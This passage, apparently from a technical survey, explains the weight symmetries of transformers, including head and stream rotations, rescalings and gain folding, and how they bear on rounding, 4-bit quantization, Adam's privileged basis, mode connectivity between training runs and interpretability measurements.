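7. Reorder the heads. Query heads can swap within their group, and whole groups can swap along with their keys and values. The attention layer's output must stay the same.
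8. Choose new gains, if desired. For any diagonal matrix G′ with no zeros on the diagonal, set the gains to G′ and replace each reading matrix W with G′⁻¹W. The queries, keys, values, neurons and output logits must stay the same.
9. Compare the output logits with the saved ones.

The change to the gains has to come first because most rotations don't commute with them. The order of the other changes matters less. For example, Q multiplies W_Q, W_K and W_V from the left, while A and B multiply them from the right, so the result is the same in either order.

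### Finding a mistake

It is easiest to find a mistake by checking after every step. If the final logits are wrong, the first intermediate value that differs from its saved copy shows where to look:

- If each token's attention logit for itself is right but its logits for other tokens are wrong, A probably pairs the wrong coordinates. At distance zero there is no rotation between query and key, so any invertible A cancels.
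- If the first layer's attention weights are right but its heads write the wrong vectors, the gains may be missing from W_V, or B may not match its inverse.
- If everything inside the first attention layer is right but the stream after it is wrong, W_O probably lacks its factor Q.

Many programs store a layer's matrix transposed, so each factor must multiply it from the other side. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write a layer as XWᵀ in *DartQuant*, a method for compressing models, so their rotation multiplies the query matrix from the right. Llama 3 8B's full query and output matrices are square, so multiplying them on the wrong side causes no size error.

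The random choices also need care, because tests on special cases can miss mistakes. If B is orthogonal, a program that uses Bᵀ instead of B⁻¹ passes the test. If A only rotates the planes, a program that doesn't divide the keys by the scales also passes.

### How much freedom there is

Without rotary encoding, the head changes in a model the size of GPT-2 small have 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 dimensions. In a rotary model of the same shape, they would have 144 × (64 + 4,096) = 599,040 dimensions, because the query-key share is smaller. Wang and Wang also give this smaller share in a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026).

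Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a stream of width 4,096, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each layer has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all of width 128, and 14,336 neurons. These sizes give 8,030,261,248 weights, which matches the "8B" in the model's name.

| Change | Calculation | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Turns and scales of queries and keys | 32 × 8 × 128 | 32,768 |
| Bases of the value vectors | 32 × 8 × 128² | 4,194,304 |
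| One rotation of the stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 |
| Scales of the neurons | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Normalisation gains | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| One vector added to every column of W_U | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 13,342,720 |

The total is about 0.17% of the weights, compared with about 0.4% for LLaMA-2 7B. Most of the difference comes from grouped-query attention, since LLaMA-2 7B has 32 value heads per layer instead of 8. Two equivalent models can look very different despite these small percentages, because the rotation alone generically changes every entry of every matrix except the gains.

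### Numerical tests

Wang and Wang compared valid and invalid head changes on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Only the valid changes preserved the outputs to machine precision.

To check whether predictions stay the same, *Same Function, Different Gradients* measures the largest difference in any output logit and the fraction of predictions whose top token changes. It tests rescaling queries and keys, or values and outputs, by matching factors. None of its classifiers changed a label. In GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters, the median fraction of changed next-token predictions was zero, except in one layer of GPT-2-large, where rescaling the queries and keys changed 0.0492% of predictions, or about one in 2,000. The paper attributes this exception to finite precision.

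*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harsher test. Its method is meant to let many participants train and run a model together without any of them being able to collect a working copy. Each participant holds a few layers, and random changes of basis at the boundaries between participants regularly make older pieces incompatible with newer ones. The method stores extra matrices for the normalisation layers and skip connections, so it changes the program as well as the weights, but it has the same rounding problem.

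Long and colleagues made 10,000 successive changes to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B in 32-bit arithmetic, and perplexity moved by less than 0.01. When they instead combined layers from different points in the sequence, perplexity rose above 60,000, about as bad as a randomly initialised model's, even though each layer had worked with the other layers from its own version.

### Rounding errors

Computers round after almost every operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each 100.4 rounds to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. Reordering neurons can therefore change the last digits of an MLP's output.

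*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even two programs running the same weights generally return different logits, because they add numbers in different orders and round intermediate values differently. A sensible standard for a translated model is therefore that its logits differ from the original's by about as much as the original's differ between two such programs.

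Some changes cause no rounding error. For example, doubling W_V and halving W_O changes only the exponents of binary floating-point numbers, so the result should match bit for bit unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format. This makes it a good first test of the code, because any difference needs explaining.

For other changes, we can separate rounding from mistakes by repeating the comparison at higher precision. Going from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, while the error from a wrong transpose stays about the same size. Some programs compute the normalisation in 32 bits whatever the format of the weights, and we have to change this to 64 bits for the test to work.

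### Badly conditioned matrices

The choice of A and B affects how much the rounding errors grow. Take this B, which is invertible but has nearly equal rows:

```
B = | 1  1    |      B⁻¹ = |  101  -100 |
    | 1  1.01 |            | -100   100 |
```

Multiplying the value vector (0.3, 0.7) by B gives (1, 1.007), and multiplying by B⁻¹ restores it. If the computer keeps only three significant digits, it stores (1, 1.01), which B⁻¹ turns into (0, 1). The rounding error of 0.003 becomes an error of 0.3 in each coordinate.

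The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest such factor. It is about 400 for this B and exactly 1 for a rotation. A 128 by 128 matrix of independent normal random numbers typically has a condition number of several hundred, so it is a poor choice for B even though it is almost certainly invertible.

Long and colleagues avoid the problem by using either rotations or products of a rotation, a diagonal matrix and another rotation. The diagonal entries lie between se^(−ε) and se^ε for a chosen scale s, so the condition number is at most e^(2ε), or 1.22 for ε = 0.1. These products still vary in all d_h² dimensions. But the bounds multiply when we apply many changes in sequence, so a hundred changes with ε = 0.01 can reach a condition number of 7.4.

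Rounding errors matter even for rotations. Rounding to 32-bit numbers changes an entry by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, but rounding to BF16, the 16-bit format in which many models store their weights, can change it by 0.4%. In the 10,000-step test, errors in both 16-bit formats built up until the models were unusable. Applying every change to a high-precision copy and rounding only the version in use made the drift negligible. For a single translation, this means doing all the steps in 64-bit numbers and converting back once at the end. The converted model is then very close to the original but not exactly equivalent.

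### Why the generated text can still differ

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. If the two highest logits are 8.0003 and 8.0001, an error of 0.0002 in each can reverse their order. The two models then continue from different tokens, so the rest of their outputs can differ completely.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs that run the same models. Before the programs' outputs diverged, they chose the same tokens, but their log-probabilities already differed.

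Generated text is therefore a poor test of equivalence. A better test is to give both models the same fixed text and compare the logits at every position, after subtracting each position's average logit if step 8 also added a vector to the columns of W_U. If no logit differs by more than δ, the top token can change only where the original's two highest logits are within 2δ of each other. If the top token changes where that gap was 0.5, the translation probably contains a mistake, because 32-bit rounding should not move logits nearly that far. The test covers only predictions, and two equivalent models can diverge with further training, as Kim found.

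### Equal models that separate when rounded to few bits

Quantization to 4 bits leaves at most 16 possible values for each number. A common method sets a step size of one seventh of a vector's largest entry, divides each entry by that step, and rounds to whole numbers. One large entry then makes the step too coarse for all the others.

Suppose the vector (25, 1, 1, 1) enters a matrix column (0, 1, 1, 1), so the output should be 3. The step is 3.57, the three small entries round to zero, and the output is 0. Now rotate the vector with a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size:

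```
            | 1  1  1  1 |
H  =  1/2 × | 1 -1  1 -1 |      (25, 1, 1, 1) H = (14, 12, 12, 12)
            | 1  1 -1 -1 |
            | 1 -1 -1  1 |
```

The step is now 2, and the entries become 7, 6, 6 and 6 steps with no error. Their dot product with the rotated column (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) is 21 − 18 = 3. These numbers are chosen to come out exactly. In a real model, the rotation reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

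Bento and Seabra give a general bound in which the worst-case squared error is proportional to the square of the largest entry. A rotation keeps the vector's length, so at best it can reduce the largest entry to the length divided by √d, when all entries have the same size. The same rotation is used for every token, so it generally can't reach this limit for all of them.

In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used this to quantize the weights, activations and stored keys and values of LLaMA-2 models to 4 bits. They folded the gains, rotated the stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, and built another Hadamard matrix into each head's values and outputs. The keys and the MLP neurons needed extra multiplications while the model ran.

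They also replaced the Hadamard matrix on the stream with a random orthogonal one. At full precision both versions give the same predictions. At 4 bits, LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity was 6.10 with the Hadamard matrix and 7.45 with the random one, probably because a Hadamard matrix spreads a single large entry evenly, while a random rotation of width 4,096 leaves some entries nearly four times as large as an even spread would. At 8 bits the choice hardly matters, as the Hadamard version's perplexity was 5.50, against 5.47 without quantization.

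Bento and Seabra's GaugeQuant, from July 2026, learns its rotations instead. The part of the loss that trains the rotations never changes the weights, so the model should differ only by its rotations from a control fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The two models have the same perplexity at 16-bit precision but very different perplexities with 4-bit weights.

| Model | In 4 bits | Perplexity before quantization | One version | Another version |
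|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (Ashkboos and colleagues) | everything | 5.47 | 7.45 (random) | 6.10 (Hadamard) |
| LLaMA-2 70B (Ashkboos and colleagues) | everything | 3.32 | 4.07 (random) | 3.79 (Hadamard) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B (Bento and Seabra) | weights | 9.56 | 27.69 (not rotated) | 16.76 (learned) |
| LLaMA-2 7B (Bento and Seabra) | weights | 4.08 | 13.22 (not rotated) | 5.45 (learned) |

The two LLaMA-2 7B rows aren't comparable, because Bento and Seabra used only one short stretch of text. Lower perplexity didn't always come with more accurate answers. When activations were also in 4 bits, the learned rotations raised Qwen's average accuracy on five reasoning tasks from 39.95% to 42.25%, but lowered LLaMA-2 7B's from 60.86% to 59.40%.

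The best rotation also depends on the text used to choose it. Shao and colleagues report results for a quantized LLaMA-2 7B on the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text. The model's perplexity was 38.24 with rotations tuned on that dataset and 45.13 with rotations tuned on Wikipedia text. Their own method looks for a rotation that spreads the activations evenly, without tuning on the model's predictions. It takes about three hours for a 70-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card.

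Other kinds of compression work better with other rotations. *ProcrustesGPT* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2025) looks for rotations that bring the weight matrices close to a form with fewer parameters, such as a sum of Kronecker products (large matrices built from scaled copies of a small one).

Few of the changes in the procedure still give exactly the same model after quantization. If each column of a weight matrix has its own step size and the program rounds to the nearest step, reordering the neurons before rounding gives the same model as reordering them after. Rescaling a neuron generally doesn't, because it changes one row of W_2, which can change the largest entry in every column and therefore the column's step size. If groups of 128 neighbouring weights within a column share a step size, even reordering can change the result, because it changes which weights are grouped together.

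## Which equivalent version training produces

Equivalent weights give the same predictions, so they have the same training loss. Training still ends at one particular set of weights, which depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain gradient descent treats rotated versions of a model alike, but Adam does not. Adam and its variants have trained most transformers.

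### Gradient descent and rotations

Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. If rotating the whole model leaves the loss unchanged, the chain rule gives the rotated matrix WQ the gradient GQ. A step of size η then produces

WQ − ηGQ = (W − ηG)Q,

which is the rotated version of the ordinary result. The matrices that read the stream behave the same way, with Qᵀ on the left. Two models that start as rotated copies and see the same data therefore stay rotated copies throughout training.

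Suppose the random start is as likely to produce the rotated weights as the original ones, for every Q. The same is then true of the trained weights, so no direction of the stream is special in advance. Independent normal entries of equal variance meet this condition. Uniformly distributed entries don't quite meet it, as *Do Words Matter?* (2026) notes in an appendix. The argument also assumes that the normalisation layers have no separate gain for each coordinate, because such gains are trained and act along the coordinate axes.

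One step of gradient descent can make equivalent weights no longer equivalent. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its loss is (ab)²/2, and the step size is 0.1. One step from (1, 1) leads to (0.9, 0.9), whose product is 0.81. One step from (2, 0.5), which also has product 1, leads to (1.95, 0.3), whose product is 0.585. In the second case, the larger weight has the smaller gradient, so it moves too little to preserve the equivalence, and the smaller weight moves too much.

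The initial scales can persist through training. Singh (2026) recalls in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that, for a head without rotary encoding, gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves the matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K. At a head width of 64, this matrix has 2,080 independent entries, so the initial weights determine about half of the head's 4,096 redundant query-key parameters.

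Kim tested the effect of scale by rescaling a model partway through training. After the first 10,000 steps, Kim multiplied one matrix of each pair in layer ℓ by e^(0.2ℓ) and divided its partner by the same factor. After 5,000 more steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the edited model's perplexity was 24.62, compared with 20.84 for an unedited copy. When Kim also rescaled the pairs to equal size at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards, the edited model's perplexity was 20.85. Ordinary training can also unbalance the pairs. In some deep layers of Pythia 410M, the query and key matrices came to differ in size by a factor of up to about six.

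### Why Adam depends on the axes

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this reduces every gradient entry to its sign, apart from a small constant in the divisor. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Adam moves both down by the same amount, a step proportional to −(1, 1). Now rotate the coordinates with

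```
Q = |  0.6  0.8 |
    | -0.8  0.6 |
```

The gradient becomes (1, 3), and Adam again steps along −(1, 1). Rotating this step back gives −(1.4, −0.2), so the second weight moves up instead of down. Gradient descent would step along −(3, 1) with or without the rotation.

Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs causes no such difference, because reordering only rearranges the squared entries and flipping signs leaves them unchanged. Adam therefore doesn't favour coordinate 5 over coordinate 12, but it can favour coordinate axes over the directions between them.

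Singh tested this inside attention heads by training two copies of a small transformer on addition modulo 47, with the same data in the same order. One copy started with each head's query and key matrices rotated together at random, so both copies began with the same function. To control for rounding, another pair started with a difference of about one part in ten million.

With Adam, the rotated copies' logits differed about 10,000 times as much as the control's at the first step. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. Copies trained with SGD (stochastic gradient descent) or with a version of Adam that uses one shared divisor for every weight differed no more than the control did. With Muon, an optimizer that works on whole matrices, the rotated copies drifted apart later, but so did the control.

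The choice of coordinates can thus affect which function Adam finds, as well as which equivalent version of that function. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a much simpler setting, where even a small rotation of the data changes which linear classifier Adam reaches.

### Large values on a few coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, then looked for preferred axes in a smaller model, with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 at some point in a large test batch.

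They measured this with kurtosis, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If the axes have no special role, each feature should point in a random direction. In a wide space, the coordinates of random directions and sums of those coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector of width 1,280 with one nonzero entry has a kurtosis close to 1,280. A value well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, though a value of 3 doesn't rule one out.

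The model's kurtosis was far above 3. Elhage and colleagues then tested two explanations other than the optimizer:

- LayerNorm depends on the axes, so they trained a model with RMSNorm and a single gain instead. It performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.
- Floating-point arithmetic loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, so it might help to keep large features on separate coordinates. They applied a random rotation to every matrix of the trained RMSNorm model. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between random seeds.

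The second test left open whether rounding matters during training, so they also trained two models with fixed rotations built into the program. One used the same rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream, and the other used a different rotation each time. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3.

In the model with one shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared after each layer rotated its input back into the coordinates in which its weights are stored. With separate rotations, only small tails appeared in those coordinates, mostly in early layers. The large values therefore follow the coordinates of the stored weights, and seem to depend on many layers sharing them. This is consistent with Adam being the cause, since it rescales gradients in those coordinates, but Elhage and colleagues did not claim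 to have proved it.

### Changing the optimizer

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) later trained GPT-2 models with several optimizers in *From Attention to Activation*. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which, like Adam, divides each gradient by its typical size) and about 3 with SGD. Kurtosis stayed high in models trained without biases or with a single-gain RMSNorm. *S2D* (2026), a paper on quantization, cites another comparison in which kurtosis minus 3 exceeded 100 in models trained with Adam and was much lower in those trained with SGD.

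The SGD model trained most slowly and had the highest perplexity, so large coordinates might simply come with better training. Kaul and colleagues addressed this with OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with fixed orthogonal matrices before computing Adam's averages. The optimizer therefore applies Adam's rescaling in coordinates unrelated to those of the weights. Combined with a change to the softmax that lets a head attend to nothing, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. The softmax change alone had not removed the large coordinates.

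The resulting models also performed almost as well after simple 4-bit quantization of their weights, which raised the perplexity of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 13.3 to 13.6. The same method raised the perplexity of the public GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, from 23.2 to 7,982.

These results are strong evidence that Adam's rescaling in the weights' own coordinates causes most of the effect, but they don't fully explain why the effect takes the form of a few very large values. Kaul and colleagues observe that the largest weights are those that act on the large coordinates, so Adam must have given them relatively large updates, but this mostly describes the growth rather than explaining it. OrthoAdam still depends on a choice of axes, though a different one, so a kurtosis of 3 doesn't mean that an optimizer treats all rotated versions alike.

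### A privileged basis does not prevent rotation

A privileged basis in the stream is compatible with the result that the whole model can be rotated. That result concerns what the model computes with given weights, whereas Adam affects which weights training reaches. The loss of Elhage and colleagues' rotated model was almost unchanged, and rotating the activations of their original model lowered the kurtosis to about 3. The trained weights are therefore unusual among the equivalent weights, all of which give the same predictions.

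MLP neurons are a different case, because there the activation function itself rules out rotation, whatever optimizer trained the model.

Someone who received a randomly rotated copy of an Adam-trained model might be able to partly recover the original version by looking for a rotation that concentrates the activations on a few coordinates again. At best, this would find the axes with large values, but not their original order or signs. If the rest of the residual stream has no preferred axes, its original coordinates could not be recovered this way.

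### Comparing separate training runs

Separate runs almost never match exactly, so in the strict sense they aren't equivalent. A looser question is whether they would be nearly the same model if we first undid the arbitrary choices of order, scale and rotation. Researchers usually test this by moving along the straight line between two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, and measuring the barrier:

the largest value of L(tθ_A + (1−t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1−t)L(θ_B), for t between 0 and 1,

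where L is the loss. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity.

A high barrier between two unaligned models is little evidence that they compute different functions. If we copy a model and flip the signs of one head's value and output matrices, the copy computes the same function, but halfway between the two models both matrices are zero and the head writes nothing. Flipping the signs back removes the barrier. A low barrier doesn't prove that two models are equivalent either, since models with the same loss can make different predictions.

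According to *BUMP* (2026), Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that SGD solutions are linearly connected once their neurons are in matching order. In 2023, results from a method called Git Re-Basin supported this, but only for networks with LayerNorm that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Transformers have many symmetries besides neuron reordering, so aligning them takes more work.

Tran and colleagues align attention layers in two stages:

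1. They compare every head of one model with every head of the other, using the distances between their query-key products and between their value-output products. A standard matching algorithm then finds the order with the lowest total distance.
2. For each matched pair, they look for the matrix A that brings the query and key matrices closest together, and do the same with B for the values and outputs. Without rotary encoding, they start from the best orthogonal matrix and improve it by gradient descent over all invertible ones. With rotary encoding, each plane of the queries and keys needs its own angle and scale, which they find by a search over a single number.

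Before the first comparison, they subtract the mean from each row of the query-key product, giving as their reason that softmax's output stays the same when a constant is added to all its inputs. This subtraction generally changes the attention weights. It leaves them unchanged when the entries of every input vector have the same sum, as they do after LayerNorm with folded gains and no offset.

They applied this method to pairs of image and language models that differ only in the parts they had reset and retrained, and tested 25 points along each line:

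| Retrained part | Low-loss straight path after alignment? |
|---|---|
| First attention layer | yes |
| All attention layers | yes |
| First transformer layer, including its MLP | yes, except on ImageNet |
| Whole model, small datasets | yes |
| Whole model, ImageNet, WikiText-103, Enwik8 or One Billion Word | no |

In six-layer models with only the first attention layer retrained, reordering heads alone left 41 to 96% of the original barrier. Also applying the best orthogonal matrices reduced this to 10 to 16%, and the full method reduced it to about 7 to 11%. So most of the barrier came from arbitrary coordinates inside the heads.

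Tran and colleagues suggest that large datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for straight paths. Another explanation is that their method has no step for rotating the residual stream. When most of a model is frozen, the retrained part has to read and write in the coordinates that the frozen layers use, so the streams already match. Two fully retrained models have no frozen layers to keep their streams matched. The successes on small datasets show that mismatched streams don't always cause a barrier, but they could easily cause one in a larger model.

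Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, do include this rotation. They convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm, fit one orthogonal matrix for the whole stream, and match heads and neurons. A second method refines this alignment by training on the task loss. They report paths with low or even zero barriers between independently trained Vision Transformers and between GPT-2 models.

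The two papers don't contradict each other, since a failed search can't show that no better alignment exists. Tran and colleagues make this point too, and add that there is generally no way to certify the best alignment. They also object that Theus and colleagues treat the query-key and value-output products as fixed descriptions of a head and don't align the matrices behind them. This matters for the path because the average of two rank-64 products can have rank 128, which no head of width 64 can compute. Theus and colleagues also try soft reorderings, which blend several neurons. These can improve the merged model but don't preserve the function exactly, so a path found with them is weaker evidence about equivalence. Applying the residual rotation and the alignment inside heads to the same fully trained models would show how much of the remaining barrier each explains.

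Even a perfect alignment wouldn't make runs with different optimizers equivalent. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the singular values of MLP input matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions) in GPT-2 models. AdamW produced a few unusually large ones, while Muon's were more concentrated. Rotating the stream and reordering neurons leave these values unchanged, so neither can turn one pattern into the other, although differences in the gains could account for part of the gap. The straight line between two runs crossed a large loss barrier even when both used the same optimizer. They also found other paths with low loss, including between AdamW and Muon models, but the singular values changed gradually along those paths.

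Singh's rotated copies show that a shared start isn't always enough either. On character-level text, averaging two Adam-trained copies raised the loss by 0.052 nats even after aligning their heads, while averaging copies trained with SGD, Muon or the shared-divisor version of Adam raised it by essentially nothing. The increase also disappeared when the Adam copies shared a short initial period of training.

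### One rotation between runs

McCann's preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares activations instead of weights. It makes the strong claim that independently trained transformers "compute the same function" in stream coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes from two-layer models of about 104,000 parameters each, trained on a bracket-matching task, and from nine runs of Pythia-70m, whose stream has width 512.

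The main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a kind of learned feature dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Explained variance measures how well the decoder does this, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector.

McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia run to another run's activations. Average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in most of them. McCann then used a single batch of text to fit the rotation that best maps one run's activations onto the other's. Applying this rotation before the autoencoder raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

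This result is useful for reusing a dictionary, but it is weak evidence that the runs share a function or even the same features. On the toy model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations also scored 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct vectors well when only their overall spread is right, and fitting a rotation helps match that spread. A stricter measure is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. On Pythia, the average correlation was nearly zero before rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

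McCann set thresholds for several other tests before the analysis, and most of the comparisons between runs failed them:

| Comparison of toy runs after alignment | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | below 0.0001 | three of four pairs passed |
| Worst average squared difference in any weight matrix | below 0.001 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation between the effects of removing each component | above 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

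The first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the task has definite answers and any two accurate models must nearly agree. The weight test may have been too strict, since McCann searched only rotations inside heads, while heads without rotary encoding allow any invertible matrix. The last row is stronger evidence that the toy runs differ by more than a function-preserving change, because such a change can reorder the heads but can't alter the effect of removing a whole head or MLP. Unless the alignment paired the wrong heads, the runs divide the computation differently between their components.

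McCann also fits a separate rotation at each depth. If these rotations reflect an exact symmetry, they should agree, because skip connections require the same rotation throughout the model.

The claim that the rotation is uniformly random is also doubtful. In the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to examine this claim most closely. The evidence is that the rotation's eigenvalues and its distance from the identity match those of a random rotation almost perfectly, and that no reordering of coordinates is much closer to it. But these measures combine all 512 directions. If the rotation carried ten axes of one model exactly onto ten axes of the other, its distance from the nearest reordering would fall by only about 1%.

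The work on Adam would lead us to expect large coordinates along a few axes. A uniformly random rotation spreads large coordinates out and brings the kurtosis to about 3. If two runs both have large coordinates, as Adam-trained models usually do, a random rotation can't turn one run's activations into the other's. A rotation that did so would have to map large coordinates to large coordinates, possibly in a different order and with different signs, but it could rotate the remaining directions freely.

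Another of McCann's figures is hard to explain if the runs differ by a random rotation. Before any rotation was applied, the decoder directions of different Pythia runs already had an average best cosine similarity above 0.9. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 unrelated directions would usually be below 0.2. McCann takes the figure to mean that the decoders agree while the encoders don't, but rotating the activations should rotate both. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, with many of their directions barely changing during training. Training them from different random weights would test this.

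McCann says the account would be refuted if, for some pair of much larger models, rotation failed to improve on applying the autoencoder directly. This test is too easy to pass, because a rotation fitted to the activations will nearly always help. A more informative test would be to fit one rotation for all depths, build it into the weights, and check whether the large coordinates line up and whether removing matching components has the same effect.

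## What can and cannot be read from the weights

People who study a trained model usually have only one set of weights, although many others would give the same predictions. If changing the weights alters a quantity but leaves the function the model computes the same, that quantity describes the particular weights and not the function. Yao and colleagues state this rule for internal activations, but it applies equally well to the weights themselves.

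In the worked example on attention logits, the 3 by 2 matrix W_Q has singular values of 1.73 and 1 before the change A, and 7.21 and 0.24 after it. The query-key product has singular values of 4.12 and 1.03 in both versions, so the imbalance in the second pair comes from the choice of A and is not evidence that the head hardly uses one of its two query directions. Without rotary encoding, we can choose an A that makes every singular value of W_Q equal to one, provided W_Q has full column rank.

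### Which measurements pass the test

The table applies the rule to some common measurements of a transformer that uses RMSNorm, has its gains folded into the neighbouring weights, and does not normalise queries or keys.

| Quantity | Do the known changes preserve it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single entry of W_Q | no | Changing the head's basis or rotating the stream alters it |
| Singular values of W_Q | no | A stretches the queries; in a rotary head, the scales of the planes do |
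| Singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ | yes | A cancels, and rotating the stream leaves singular values alone |
| Angle between two keys | no | A stretches some directions more than others, even in a rotary head |
| Angle between two stream directions | yes | RMSNorm allows only rotations of the stream, which keep angles |
| Length of a neuron's input weights | depends on the activation function | ReLU neurons and the ungated branch of SwiGLU allow rescaling; GELU and SiLU don't |
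| Index of a head or neuron | no | Heads and neurons can change places |
| A neuron's contribution to the output logits | yes, up to a constant shared by all tokens | Rescaling cancels between activation and output weights, rotation between output weights and W_U |

In a rotary head, the third row holds for W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ at every distance t.

What can be read from the weights depends on the model's normalisation. If the normalisation gains have not been folded into the weight matrices, we can move part of a gain into W_Q and W_K without changing any prediction. This changes the singular values of the query-key product. Without any normalisation, the residual stream allows every invertible change of basis, so the angles between its directions mean nothing by themselves. With LayerNorm, we can add the same number to every entry of a vector that a layer writes, and the predictions stay the same,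 but angles can change. For example, the directions (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are perpendicular, but adding 3 to each entry gives (4, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 1), whose cosine is 0.87. Subtracting each vector's mean before comparing them makes them perpendicular again.

The last row needs the neuron's activation as well as its output weights. Rescaling a SwiGLU neuron by a negative number reverses the signs of both, so the output weights alone can't show which tokens the neuron promotes.

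Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons may delete information from the stream. A change of basis S turns the input weights w_j into S⁻¹w_j and the output weights v_j into v_j S, so the dot product v_j w_j stays the same for every invertible S. The cosine also depends on the lengths of the two vectors, which only rotations preserve in general. In a model without normalisation, a cosine of −0.9 therefore partly reflects the choice of basis, while the sign of the dot product does not depend on it.

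### Keys that look alike

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store becomes large with long texts. KeyDiff shrinks it by using the cosines between keys to decide which entries to delete. Yao and colleagues point out that two equivalent models can then delete the entries of different tokens. After the deletion, the models may no longer give the same predictions.

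They derive a measure that avoids this. Replacing the key k₂ with k₁ changes a query's dot product by q(k₁ − k₂)ᵀ. The average square of this change, over the queries that the model actually produces, is

(k₁ − k₂) Ω (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ,

where Ω is the average of qᵀq. A change of basis multiplies the queries by A and the keys by A⁻ᵀ, so it cancels. In the earlier example with two rotary planes, doubling the keys' components in the first plane raised the cosine between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) from 0 to 0.6. The difference between these keys is (0, 0, 2, 0), which lies entirely in the second plane, so the new measure stays the same.

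If Ω is a multiple of the identity and all keys have the same length, the measure ranks pairs of keys in the same order as the cosine. KeyDiff may therefore work well on models as they come out of training. Yao and colleagues object only to explaining its performance by angles that can differ between equivalent models, and do not assess the performance itself.

### What one weight setting still records

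Training returns one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of those weights is worth studying. A quantity that fails the test can still indicate how the model was trained or how it will respond to quantization. For example, rotating the stream changes its kurtosis, but kurtosis distinguished models trained with Adam from models trained with SGD. The rotation also affects how far a few large values stand out, which had a large effect on perplexity at 4 bits. Even the singular values of W_Q may partly reflect the initial weights, because gradient descent with very small steps conserves W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K.

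Such a quantity doesn't support a claim about models in general until someone shows that it is stable across seeds and training runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, ran such a check on four Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. He measured how much of each head's attention goes to the immediately preceding token, at 16 points during training. Strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions in the model varied considerably more.

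Trott notes that a head's index within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to do the same job in models trained from different seeds. Swapping whole layers, however, generally changes the function the model computes, so if two models have their previous-token heads in different layers, reordering cannot explain the difference.

### Reading through products

We can avoid most of these problems by multiplying matrices before reading them. Elhage and colleagues do this for one-layer models without MLPs. For each head they compute W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ, which gives the attention logit for every pair of tokens, and W_E W_V W_O W_U, which gives how attending to each token affects every output logit. Both are path products with tokens at each end, so the choice of basis in the head and in the residual stream cancels out.

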